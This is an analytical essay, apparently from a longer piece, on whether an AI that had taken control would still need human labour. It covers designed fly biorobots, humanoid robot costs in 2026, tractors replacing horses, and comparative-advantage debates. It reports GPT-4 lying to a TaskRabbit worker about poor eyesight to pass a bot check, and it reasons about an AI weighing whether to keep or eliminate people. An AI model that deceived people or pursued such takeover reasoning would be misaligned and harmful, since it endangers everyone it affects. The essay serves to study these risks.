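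Large animals reproduce slowly, so the plan starts with small ones like fruit flies. An AI would design their DNA so that their cells could later form parts of a bigger body. Once the animals had multiplied enough, they would come together and transform into biorobots the size of a person or larger, as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly.

The commenter starts with 1,000 such flies, weighing a milligram each, and aims for ten billion biorobots of 100 kilograms:

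- starting mass: 1,000 × 1 milligram = 1 gram
- final mass: 10 billion × 100 kilograms = 1 billion tonnes
- growth: a factor of 10¹⁵, or about 50 doublings
- time: 50 doublings × 2 days = 100 days

The transformation would take a few more weeks. The biorobots could then build ordinary mines and factories, which would produce chips, power stations and conventional robots.

The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the food. In the last two days, the flies would have to add half a billion tonnes. If two thirds of that was water, and they turned a third of their dry feed into body mass, they would eat about 500 million tonnes of feed, equal to two months of the world's cereal harvest. One critic of the plan thought a billion tonnes of biomass would be easy to buy, because farmers leave about that much rice straw in their fields every year. Straw is much harder to digest than grain, though designed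 flies might manage it. Even so, collecting and delivering it in two days would need a new transport system, and the biorobots that would build it wouldn't exist yet, so growth would slow well before the hundredth day.

The finished workforce would also need food. If each biorobot ate as much as the labourer in the energy comparison, whose food takes 625 square metres of maize to grow, ten billion of them would need about 40% of the world's cropland. An AI could avoid this by feeding them bacteria grown with solar electricity, but then it would need the panels and factories that the plan was supposed to postpone.

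Other gaps are biological. Davidson asked whether metamorphosis ever combines many animals into one, since it normally changes the shape of a single animal. A 100-kilogram biorobot would need the material of 100 million flies. The nearest natural example may be the slime mould *Dictyostelium*. When food runs out, up to about 100,000 of its separate cells crawl together into a slug a few millimetres long that moves as one body. But these cells form a very simple creature, and nobody has combined whole animals into a larger one with muscles, blood vessels and nerves. Davidson also suspected that large, sophisticated organisms take longer to reproduce for reasons the plan couldn't avoid.

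He also asked how the flies would take instructions. Researchers can use visual cues and smells to make fruit flies walk along set routes and haul objects by exploiting the flies' reflexes, according to the Rowland Institute's *Rayshubskiy lab “fly microbots” paper published in PNAS* (2025). The proposal doesn't need much more than that from the flies, because only the assembled biorobots would do skilled work. AIs running on ordinary computers would control the biorobots remotely. That answers the objection about instructions, but the biorobots would still depend on chips and on some kind of receiver in each body, so the system could make most of its own flesh but little of its control hardware.

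The hardest part is probably the design. A critic in the same discussion argued that an AI that understood biology well enough to do it would already be a superintelligence and would hardly need the plan. The commenter replied that accurate simulations might be enough. AIs that did research a hundred times as fast as people could do one or two centuries' worth of work on them in a year or two, and use a limited number of experiments to correct the simulations' errors.

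Another sceptic doubted that thinking could replace experiments to that extent. A weather model trained only on British data would probably forecast American weather badly, however clever its makers were. Some faults in a biorobot would appear only after it had worked for weeks or months, and each correction would take at least that long to test. Parasites and predators would adapt to the new animals in the meantime. The best evidence so far supports the sceptic, because even the minimal cell's simulation was slow and relied on years of laboratory measurements. AI could change this quickly, but a fly has many cells, and a simulation would have to predict how they would behave when joined to the cells of 100 million other flies.

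Existing biology counts in the proposal's favour. Fly populations double in days, cattle survive outdoors despite parasites, and algae live on light and a few simple nutrients. Davidson accepted that AI might skip factory-built robots and go straight to some form of advanced biotechnology. But no organism has yet combined all of these abilities with the ability to build a mine.

None of the plan's advantages would extend to people. The plan is fast because it uses animals that mature in a week, while a human takes about eighteen years. Its workers would have DNA designed for the job and would obey signals from an AI. If the plan succeeded, an AI would have living workers made from common elements, and it would have no more reason to keep human workers than if it had built steel robots.

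## What an hour of physical work costs while robots are scarce

An AI that wanted physical work done next month, before robots or biorobots had multiplied, would have to use the bodies that already exist. About 3.5 billion people have jobs, while manufacturers will probably ship 50,000 to 60,000 humanoid robots in 2026. If 60,000 of those robots each ran for 8,000 hours a year at half a person's pace, they would do the work of about 120,000 full-time employees, less than a tenth of Amazon's workforce.

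Scarcity can therefore matter more than price. Even if a robot did a job for half what a person charged, the AI would soon run out of robots and have to hire people for everything else. People could be the best workers available for years, even if no one designing a worker from scratch would choose a human body.

### Existing bodies and new ones

Most of the cost of producing an adult worker has already been paid. By a common estimate, a middle-income American family spends roughly $300,000 raising a child to 17, and public schools spend about $200,000 more. Spread over 72,000 hours of work, that comes to about $7 an hour, but whoever paid it would wait eighteen years for the first hour. An AI that hires an adult avoids both the expense and the wait, and gets someone who can already talk, climb stairs and perhaps wire a socket.

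The purchase price of a robot also stops mattering once someone has paid it. An AI that already controlled a warehouse full of humanoids would keep using them as long as their running costs were lower than a human worker's wage. It would have to count the full price only when it wanted more robots, which would be soon because so few exist.

### The break-even formula

To decide whether to buy that robot or hire a person, the AI could calculate:

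robot cost per useful hour = (price ÷ lifetime hours + upkeep + energy + control) ÷ output relative to a person

Upkeep, energy and control are costs per hour of running, and control includes computing and any people who supervise the robot. The last term is the robot's hourly output divided by a person's, so a robot that works at half a person's pace scores 0.5, which doubles the cost of the same work. The robot is worth buying if the result is lower than the cost of employing a person for an hour.

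The hypothetical humanoid in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate costs $100,000 and, under an AI's expert direction, does twice as much in an hour as an average labourer. They don't say how long it lasts or what its upkeep costs. Suppose it works 6,000 hours a year for five years and needs $10,000 of upkeep a year, and that the AI's thinking is almost free, as they assume. Electricity for the robot and an onboard computer would cost about 7 cents an hour:

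($3.33 + $1.67 + $0.07 + $0) ÷ 2 = $2.53 an hour

A labourer in the United States earns about $20 an hour, so the robot would be much cheaper there. It would cost more than a worker in some other places, such as Bangladesh, which set its minimum wage for garment workers at about $113 a month in late 2023, or roughly 50 cents an hour.

### A humanoid from 2026

No robot on sale in 2026 works as well as the hypothetical one. Walker S2, a factory humanoid from the Shenzhen company UBTECH, is one of the few robots whose makers have estimated their output. The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026) quotes an executive who said it was 30 to 50% as productive as a human, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control. A person also had to change its hands when it switched tasks.

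UBTECH earned $87.6 million in revenue from 921 full-size humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, or about $95,000 each, according to KrASIA's *UBTech's full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* (2026). That average covers several models and includes services, so it isn't a list price. The 2025 average was about $109,000, based on sales reported in Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026).

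The other numbers have to be assumptions. Suppose Walker lasts five years, as Agility expects of Digit, and its annual upkeep costs 18% of its price, as Digit's annual fee for software and maintenance does of Digit's price. Suppose one person on $40 an hour can supervise 20 robots. UBTECH advertises Walker S2 for continuous operation, since it can change its own battery within three minutes, so one column below uses 8,000 hours a year. The other uses 2,000 hours, for a factory that runs a single shift.

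| Cost per hour | Hypothetical robot | Walker, day and night | Walker, one shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $3.33 | $2.38 | $9.50 |
| Upkeep | $1.67 | $2.14 | $8.55 |
| Energy | $0.07 | $0.07 | $0.07 |
| Control | $0 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Total | $5.07 | $6.59 | $20.12 |
| Output relative to a person | 2 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Cost per useful hour | $2.53 | $13 to $22 | $40 to $67 |

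On these assumptions, a Walker that ran day and night would break even with a $20 labourer at 33% of human output, which is within UBTECH's range. On a single shift, it would have to match a person's output. But most humanoids are in China, where a factory worker costs very roughly $6 an hour, so a Walker running day and night would have to work 10% faster than a person to break even. UBTECH hopes to reach 80% of human performance by 2027, which would bring the cost of an hour's human work down to about $8.

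Supervision is the least certain of these costs. If one person could watch only four robots, a useful hour at half the human pace would cost $29 instead of $13. If the robots needed no human supervision and computing were almost free, it would cost about $9. A highly capable AI could lower the cost this way without any change to the robot's body.

An AI that built its own robots would also avoid paying the manufacturer's margin. UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives a gross margin of 44.7% for the whole company. If its humanoids earn the same margin, each costs about $53,000 to make and deliver. That figure doesn't include all of UBTECH's research and other overheads, and the company still lost 339 million yuan (about $50 million) over the half-year.

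### Fast jobs and slow jobs

A robot's output relative to a person's varies so much between jobs that a single figure can mislead. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a PIABOT Robotics robot that tapped holes in seat-belt parts. A worker took about 18 seconds for each part, and the robot took as little as 12.9. At that speed, the robot would do 40% more than the worker. If it cost as much to run as Walker, a useful hour would cost less than $5, which is below even a Chinese wage, but 12.9 seconds was the robot's best time, not its average.

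Cloth is much harder to handle. In June 2026, the company Aitu said its garment-factory humanoid was 20 to 30% as efficient as a human, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026). In a demonstration, the robot took ten seconds to bring a piece of fabric to the table. Yet Aitu told Xinhua in July that the robot could pay for itself in about 18 months at its current efficiency. At 25% of a worker's pace, a robot running day and night would do as much as one full-time worker, whose labor costs about $12,000 a year at $6 an hour. To pay for itself in 18 months, the robot would have to cost no more than $18,000, even with free upkeep. Aitu must therefore be assuming that the robot will be much cheaper than Walker or that the worker it replaces earns more than $6 an hour.

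BMW's logistics chief for the trial in South Carolina said in August that Figure AI's humanoids were "still slower than humans" at moving parts from containers into trolleys (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, 2026). The same year, a Figure 03 had almost matched a human intern at sorting packages on a conveyor belt. That work is more repetitive than fetching parts, which may explain the difference.

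Homes are harder still because each is different. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure AI's robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. A model trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%. A robot that fails 44% of the time may still save very little work, because somebody has to check every bed and remake the bad ones.

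A simpler machine is sometimes cheaper than either a person or a humanoid. Ben Armstrong, who runs a research centre on industrial performance at MIT, told the New York Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", as Carscoops reports. Car factories gave most of their easily automated jobs to simpler machines long ago. The jobs people still do there mostly need good hands, judgement or frequent changes of task, so a humanoid has to compete with people at what people do best.

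### How many humanoids there are

Estimates of how many humanoids manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) estimates more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. GDN Online (2026) reports another estimate of 19,100. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, quotes the head of a Chinese industry body, who counted more than 40,000 from China alone.

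Much of the disagreement may be about what counts as a humanoid. UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids of all kinds in that half-year, only 921 of them full-size, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). Counterpoint can't have counted them all, because it ranks UBTECH fourth, well behind AGIBOT with 9,700. Adding the roughly 15,000 smaller robots would raise Counterpoint's total to about 37,000.

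Manufacturers shipped another 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter, bringing the total for the first nine months above 38,000, according to Counterpoint figures reported in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). AGIBOT (2026) says Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the whole year, while the rival firm expects about 60,000.

Most of these robots don't do ordinary physical work. Counterpoint found that over 60% of the first half's shipments were for entertainment, research and producing training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing and logistics took 5%, together about 4,000 robots in six months. By comparison, factories install about half a million conventional industrial robots a year.

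Some of the 4,000 are probably in trials. 潮新闻's reporter returned to a Zeekr car factory and found that its humanoids had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment. Other manufacturers refused visits, most often because their robots were also away for adjustment. Companies may also buy humanoids before the robots save them any money. UBTECH's executive said manufacturers were racing to order them because they feared a competitor such as Tesla would get ahead.

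The robots are improving quickly. In November 2026, UBTECH introduced Walker S3, which runs for up to eight hours on a charge and has five to six times the computing power of its predecessor, according to TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026). The company intends it for sorting, carrying, loading machines and inspection, with trials in mines and energy facilities. UBTECH aimed to make 10,000 humanoids in 2026 but sold fewer than 1,000 full-size ones in the first half of the year.

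### AI-directed human labour

In the meantime, AI could make people more productive. A phone, a camera and an earpiece cost a few hundred dollars, less than a hundredth of the price of a Walker. Besides advising each worker, an AI could redesign the way whole factories run and coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise the world's physical output about tenfold, and they reach that figure by multiplying three estimates:

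- Advice could make each worker about twice as productive, close to the best workers in a firm today.
- Better planning could make each firm about three times as productive, close to the best firms.
- The number of manual workers could double as AI took over office work and its former employees looked for other jobs.

These multiply to twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to ten.

Critics have questioned the statistics behind the first estimate. In one of the studies that Davidson and Hadshar use, a worker one standard deviation above average produces 1.2 times the average. They assume that productivity follows a normal distribution and take the best workers to be three standard deviations above average, which gives 1.6 times. A second study gives 1.9. One critic objected that assuming a normal distribution rules out a few workers being many times better than the rest. If such workers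 exist, and AI could bring others up to their level, the gain would be much larger than twofold.

A defender replied that studies of manual work usually find something close to a bell curve, and that extreme differences show up mainly in elite intellectual jobs. Davidson and Hadshar's footnotes cite both kinds of result. In the study with the widest spread, people three standard deviations up produce 25 times as much as the median, but that study covered researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, not labourers, and nobody stacks boxes 25 times as fast as a colleague. The critic has a better case for jobs where mistakes do serious damage, because an electrician who never causes a fire may be worth far more than you would guess from counting the sockets they install.

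The other two estimates look weaker. The best firms may be productive partly because they hire the best workers, in which case multiplying the first two factors counts some of the gain twice. These firms may also have better equipment, which advice can't provide. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by using a less extreme standard for firms (two standard deviations instead of three), which gives a range of 1.7 to 3.7. On the third factor, a reader pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so the manual workforce probably couldn't double quickly.

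The third factor also wouldn't make work cheaper, because twice as many workers need twice the wages. The first factor would, if advice doubled a labourer's output without raising the $20 wage. Work that used to take an hour would then cost $10, less than the $13 for a Walker at its best. The hypothetical robot at $2.53 would still be cheaper, but its advantage would shrink from eightfold to fourfold, because the eightfold figure compares a robot that has expert direction with a person who doesn't.

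Parts of this arrangement already exist. Warehouse workers have followed instructions from a computer voice in a headset for decades, and apps direct millions of drivers. An AI can also hire people through ordinary errand services. In a safety test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, after claiming to have poor eyesight. A researcher carried out the model's steps in the web browser. That task involved no physical work, but an AI could book someone to collect a parcel or photograph a building in the same way.

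In a 2025 podcast, Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described a "really scary future" in which AI can do everything except physical tasks (Al-Sibai, *Anthropic Researchers Warn That Humans Could End Up Being “Meat Robots”*). People would wear earphones and glasses while an AI watched through cameras and told them what to do. Bricken called them "human meat robots". His colleague Sholto Douglas quickly added that AIs wouldn't necessarily want this.

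Douglas was mainly worried about jobs. He expected AI to replace many office workers within two to five years, even if algorithms stopped improving, and thought people would then be valuable mostly for physical work, for which they make "fantastic robots". The scenario both researchers described depends on software improving faster than robots do, and it would end when robots caught up. Neither claimed that human bodies are a good design.

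### How soon AI could do without people

Ajeya Cotra's idea of self-sufficient AI gives a definite point at which that would have happened. In a January 2026 post, Cotra counts an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair everything that broke, mine new materials and find substitutes when those ran out. The population would not yet be self-sufficient if AI had the ability to run a power station but people still did the maintenance.

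Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, in a conversation with Cotra for *Asterisk*, gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median was fifty years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly because Cotra thinks robots' controllers are the bigger problem and Lee thinks their bodies are. Cotra also expects shortages of AI chips to create strong pressure to automate chip factories. Lee adds that the last few failures take the longest to remove. He said that ten years before the conversation, Waymo's software already handled 99% of driving situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

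Lee also argues that production depends on knowledge nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs. 潮新闻 gives a similar example from chemical plants, where experienced workers can tell what is happening from a machine's vibration and noise. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error. An AI that had spent years advising workers through earpieces would also have recorded much of what they know.

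Cotra and Lee agree more about the present. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee didn't object. She also asked whether AI might need only about a thousand people, with cameras on their heads and AI voices in their ears, many years before it became fully self-sufficient. Lee expected such an arrangement to be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people, but with tens of millions of workers, because even if robots did 99% of each job, someone would have to be nearby for the other 1%, and the jobs are spread across the world. Cotra would like someone to trace the whole supply chain, count the people it needs and track the number over time.

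In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra later divided the transition into stages, which she applies separately to AI research and to the industries that produce AI. *Adequacy* comes when machines could keep producing something, however slowly, without people. Agriculture hasn't reached it, because tractors would stand idle if all the farmers left. At *parity*, losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. *Supremacy* comes when output would rise if the people left, because their work no longer justifies the food they need or the trouble of dealing with them. An industry could therefore manage without people long before employing them stopped being worthwhile.

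### Signs from 2026

Both Cotra and Lee said what would change their minds. Lee said that rapid growth in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. He thought cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Shipments have since nearly quadrupled in a year, which counts against him. But Lee also wanted to see progress in cost and ease of repair. UBTECH's average revenue per robot has fallen by about 13% in dollars, and makers still don't publish failure rates.

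Cotra wanted evidence of better robot hands and of machines taking over more of the work that supports AI. Progress in hands is hard to judge because Walker S2 and Aitu's robot each needed different hands for different jobs. As for machines taking over more work, Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that humanoids perform individual steps well but still can't run a whole production process without people. This is close to Lee's prediction that machines will do most of each job and people the rest.

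In their conversation, Cotra asked whether a clear production trend would justify extrapolating to the number of robots that AI needs. GDN Online reports a forecast of half a million humanoids a year by 2030, which implies growth of about 70% a year from 60,000 in 2026. If that growth continued and each robot lasted five years, about 16 million would be in use at the end of 2035. Running day and night at half a person's pace, they could do as much work as 32 million people. The robots built in 2035 would need less than a tenth of the magnets the world now produces each year.

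This would put the number of robots in the range of Cotra's guess at about the time she expects self-sufficient AI. The calculation is fragile, though. Growth of 50% a year instead of 70% would leave only about 6 million robots, and a much larger population of AIs would need more work to support it. The calculation also assumes that an hour of one kind of work can replace an hour of any other. An AI with 16 million robots that could stack boxes but not splice cable would still need electricians.

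## Whether people would be kept on as workers

Early tractors could do only part of the work on a farm. They ploughed well, but they were too big and sat too low to weed between rows of growing corn, so farmers kept horses for that. Horses are therefore a useful test case for what happens to living workers when machines take over their jobs one at a time.

### How tractors replaced horses

*Economic History of Tractors in the United States* (White, 2008) dates the first commercial petrol tractors to 1902. They weighed 9 to 14 tonnes. Over the next three decades, manufacturers fixed one weakness after another. The Farmall of 1924 stood high enough to drive through growing crops and had a rotating shaft that powered the machines it towed. Rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, made tractors good at hauling. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) concludes that most American farms no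 longer needed horses by the early 1940s.

The number of horses and mules on those farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. The table combines Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of pulling power with animal counts mostly from Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
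|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 26 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 19 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 14 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | under 3 million | 97% |

Motor vehicles replaced horses much faster in towns and mines. About 3.45 million horses lived off farms in 1910, and only 380,000 in 1925.

A farm horse ate the produce of about 1.2 hectares of cropland a year. At the peak in 1915, growing feed for horses and mules took 38 million hectares, more than a quarter of the cropland that American farmers harvested. By 1960 it took 2 million. Farmers used the other 36 million hectares, roughly the area of Germany, to grow food and fibre for people. They also turned over most of the horses' pasture, another 32 million hectares, to cattle.

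Horses became cheaper as tractors spread. After inflation, a grown horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Feed became cheaper too, partly because tractors helped farmers grow more. A farmer who already owned horses could therefore afford to keep them for years, but raising new ones no longer paid. Olmstead and Rhode found that after a lasting 10% fall in the price of a grown horse relative to the cost of raising one, breeders produced 7 to 9% fewer foals per adult. By 1931 they were producing about half the foals needed to keep the population level.

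Most of the decline came from this fall in breeding. In 1940, the number of animals sent to federally inspected slaughterhouses equalled only 6% of that year's drop in the population. By 1956 the figure was 49%, and most of those animals were slaughtered for pet food. If an AI replaced human workers in the same way, it would stop training new electricians long before it stopped employing experienced ones, so the number of people in work would show the change late.

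Work animals lasted longest on small cotton and tobacco farms in the American South, where labour was cheap and few farmers could afford a tractor. Csorba reports that about two thirds of the American farms still using work animals in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year.

### Animals and microbes that kept their jobs

People still use other living workers, for different reasons:

| Worker | Job | Why people still use it | What could replace it |
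|---|---|---|---|
| Detection dog | Finding explosives, drugs and missing people | A very sensitive nose on a body that can follow a scent to its source | A cheap, portable sensor that is equally good |
| Ox | Ploughing small farms in parts of Africa and Asia | Costs less than a tractor and eats grass and straw | Cheaper small tractors, or loans to buy them |
| Yeast | Making bread, beer and some of the world's insulin | Copies itself and does complicated chemistry with little more than sugar | Cheaper chemical manufacturing |
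| Silkworm | Spinning silk | Makes a single fine thread hundreds of metres long | A good enough synthetic fibre, as nylon was for stockings |

Farmers use oxen when they can't afford machines. Human workers have the same protection while robots are scarce and expensive, but they would lose it if robots became cheap. People use dogs, yeast and silkworms because nothing else does the work as well at the price. Many human workers are still protected in this way by what their hands can do, though good robot hands would end much of that protection.

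### How people differ from horses

Unlike people, horses couldn't ask for more food, own the land they ploughed, strike or learn a new trade. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor had replaced the work of about 1.7 million people as well as the horses, and White describes how many former farm workers moved to cities and took jobs in factories and services. They could change jobs because tractors can't work in factories or offices. A sufficiently capable AI with good robots could do the new jobs too.

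Ownership may protect people better than work does. Someone who owns land, shares or robots can live on the income even if nobody wants their labour. However, property rights depend on enforcement, and an AI that had taken control might not respect them.

People's ability to resist also has mixed effects. It makes forced labour hard to maintain, but people who had built one powerful AI could, unlike horses, build another. An AI might decide that getting rid of them would take less effort than watching billions of people for signs of a rival.

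People can also bargain, provided that they have something the AI wants.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists answer that people always will. In the early nineteenth century, David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that a robot and a person can do the following in an hour:

| | Robot | Person |
|---|---|---|
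| Crates moved | 60 | 10 |
| or cables spliced | 6 | 4 |

The robot is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to splice a cable, it could have moved 10 crates. The person gives up only 2.5 crates for each cable they splice, so they have what economists call a comparative advantage in splicing.

Suppose the person splices four cables in an hour, and the AI's robot moves six crates in exchange for each. The person gets 24 crates moved, instead of the 10 they could have moved themselves in that hour. The robot saves the 40 minutes it would have needed to splice the cables, which is enough time to move 40 crates, and it has to move only 24 for the person. Both sides gain at any exchange rate between 2.5 and 10 crates per cable.

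The AI won't pay more than 10 crates, because beyond that point the robot might as well splice the cable itself. An hour of the person's work is therefore worth at most 40 minutes of the robot's:

highest hourly wage = cost of a robot for an hour × (person's output ÷ robot's output)

Output here means output in the job where the person compares best with the robot. If the robot costs $5 an hour, the person can earn up to $3.33 an hour, or about $27 for an eight-hour day. If robots become ten times cheaper, the limit falls to $2.67 a day. A labourer's food for a day, made with solar electricity, would cost about $5. The person would still have a comparative advantage in splicing and be better off with the job than without it, but the wage wouldn't keep them alive unless food became cheaper too. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* describes a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo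 with a similar result, in which wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to reproduce a worker's skills.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big* (2024) that Ricardo's arithmetic takes the continued existence of each party's labour for granted. A horse needs hay, he writes, and its work isn't always worth the price of the hay. He adds that Europeans who reached the Americas could have profited from trade with the people living there, but those people's labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

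*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives another example of how large an AI's incentive to take people's energy could be. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person spent on one, so it would gain a thousand times as much by taking the person's energy as by trading.

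Ricardo's theory doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each side can refuse to trade and keep what it has. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that horses had no such choice, so their fate isn't evidence for or against the theory. If England had conquered Portugal instead of buying its wine, it could still have divided the work efficiently, but whether the Portuguese benefited would have depended on England. A commenter on the post adds that the theory also ignores the cost of dealing with a much less capable partner. For example, someone with $77 worth of ingredients wouldn't usually let a toddler cook dinner, however little the toddler charged.

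Because of comparative advantage, the person in the example is worth hiring despite being worse than the robot at both jobs. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the common argument that an AI would bother keeping people only if they were the best way for it to get something it wants. That is too strict if keeping them uses none of the AI's resources. But if their food and land come out of the AI's own resources, people have to produce more than the AI could get by using those resources in any other way.

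### The dispute over wages

Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that wages will probably fall too low to live on. He starts with a standard model of an economy:

output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is proportional to A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ, where A is the level of technology, L is the amount of labour and K is capital such as factories and roads. If AI can do every job, each new AI adds to L. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, with land accounting for the remaining 0.1. If labour grew tenfold and nothing else changed, the wage would fall by 60%. If capital also grew tenfold, the wage would fall by only 21%, and A would have to rise by 26% to restore the original wage.

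Barnett thinks technology could keep wages up for many years, even after AI can do every job. But technology has physical limits, and investment can't create more land. He expects a growing number of AIs to bid up the price of land until a person's wage no longer buys the food grown on it. This is plausible, because the field that feeds one labourer could power about a hundred robots doing the same work. Even if 90% of what they produced went on building, repairing and directing them, the remainder would equal the work of ten labourers, so their owner could easily outbid the labourer for the field.

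He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The forecast covers only wages, and he points out that people could live well on dividends, government benefits or charity.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, replies that AI won't be a perfect substitute for people. To be one, it would have to be better than them by the same factor at every job, as he thinks engines were better than horses. If AI is a thousand times better than a person at programming but only twice as good at economics, people can specialise in economics. He also argues that new technology makes people more productive, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. Finally, he argues that people own the AIs and will spend much of the income from them on things that other people make or do, such as restaurant service and health care.

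The first argument doesn't fit the history of farming. Olmstead and Rhode found that horses and tractors were imperfect substitutes for decades, since tractors could plough long before they could weed or haul. Horses stayed in work only until manufacturers made tractors that could do the remaining tasks. The argument about technology is better, because people do use tools, but a tool adds less to the value of human work once an AI can operate it too.

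Spending by owners could protect many jobs as long as people are the owners. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* acknowledges that some customers may always want a human athlete or companion, but no law of economics guarantees enough of these jobs for everyone who needs one. And an AI that had taken control of the economy would decide for itself what to buy. Tabarrok says his argument would also fail if fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence took many jobs without making the economy grow much faster.

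### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) says she thinks they are wrong about why we don't. Ants could do plenty of useful work for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or the outsides of tall buildings.

She estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost $3 if the food were sugar, and that $5 might be enough to draw them away from foraging. Meat ants can strip the carcass of a small animal at roughly 70 grams a day, so a colony could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria. Light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour.

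According to Grace, we can't trade with ants because nobody can tell them what to do or what they would get for it. They may also be unable to remember an agreement for five minutes. Farmers have used ants against crop pests since about AD 400, but only by relying on what ants do anyway. People can understand a request and keep a promise, so they wouldn't be useless to an AI for the reason ants are useless to us. Even someone with no skills could accept payment to move out of the way, just as ants might leave a kitchen in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden if we could communicate the offer.

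Grace admits that ants have one advantage over people in this comparison, because they can do things that humans can't, while AI may eventually do everything that people can. She doubts that AI has to reach that point as soon as it becomes very powerful, so people might keep some niche uses for a while.

This is a good reason to expect an AI to hire people while robots are scarce. It doesn't raise the limit on wages, though, because an AI can give instructions to its robots too. The bargain that gives the ants honey to leave is also less secure than it looks, because it is worth no more than the cost of removing them by other means. Some people, unlike ants, would refuse such an offer on principle or sabotage whoever made it.

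### A repair crew for disasters

Some people have suggested a reason to keep humans that doesn't require them to be cheaper than robots. An AI might want a small human population as a repair crew in case a disaster stopped its machines. A severe solar storm could knock out power grids across a continent, and a faulty update could disable every robot of one design overnight. People would survive both and could restart the machines by hand. The crew would be worth keeping if its cost were less than:

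chance that all the machines stop × chance that people could restart them × value of the restart to the AI

Feeding the crew would be cheap. At 625 square metres of maize each, 10,000 people would need about six square kilometres.

The usual reply is that spare machines would make a better backup than people. An AI could store robots in several places, switched off and shielded from electrical surges, and use different designs and software so that one fault couldn't disable them all. The robots wouldn't need food or schooling, and epidemics or bad harvests wouldn't affect them as they would people. Each generation of people would also have to learn how to restart chip factories, even though the factories might never stop.

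The proposal's best feature is that people and machines tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of disabling the stored robots and, independently, a 10% chance of disabling the crew. Both would fail in one disaster in a thousand. Replacing the crew with a second, independent store of robots that also had a 1% chance of failure would reduce this to one in ten thousand. So the crew is useful mainly against some fault that all machines might share. Biorobots might resist such a fault as well as people do, and the AI could design them to obey.

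An AI would have trouble keeping a human crew both obedient and useful. People would be useful in an emergency because they can improvise, but conditioning them to be docile and content might destroy that ability. If the AI left them free, they might turn against it. Even if the AI solved this problem, a crew of 10,000 would be about one person for every 800,000 alive today. The human species would survive, but the AI would still not need almost everyone alive now.

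### What being a poor worker implies for survival

If machines became better and cheaper than people at every job, an AI would lose one reason to keep people alive. But it would kill them only if it also placed little or no value on people for their own sake, had the power to harm them or take what they need to survive, and stood to gain more than it lost by doing so.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI would gain little by taking the sunlight that falls on Earth, but enough to make it do so. An AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would lose less than a billionth of its energy by leaving a gap for that light. He compares asking it to leave the gap to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he wouldn't necessarily pay for something he had no interest in.

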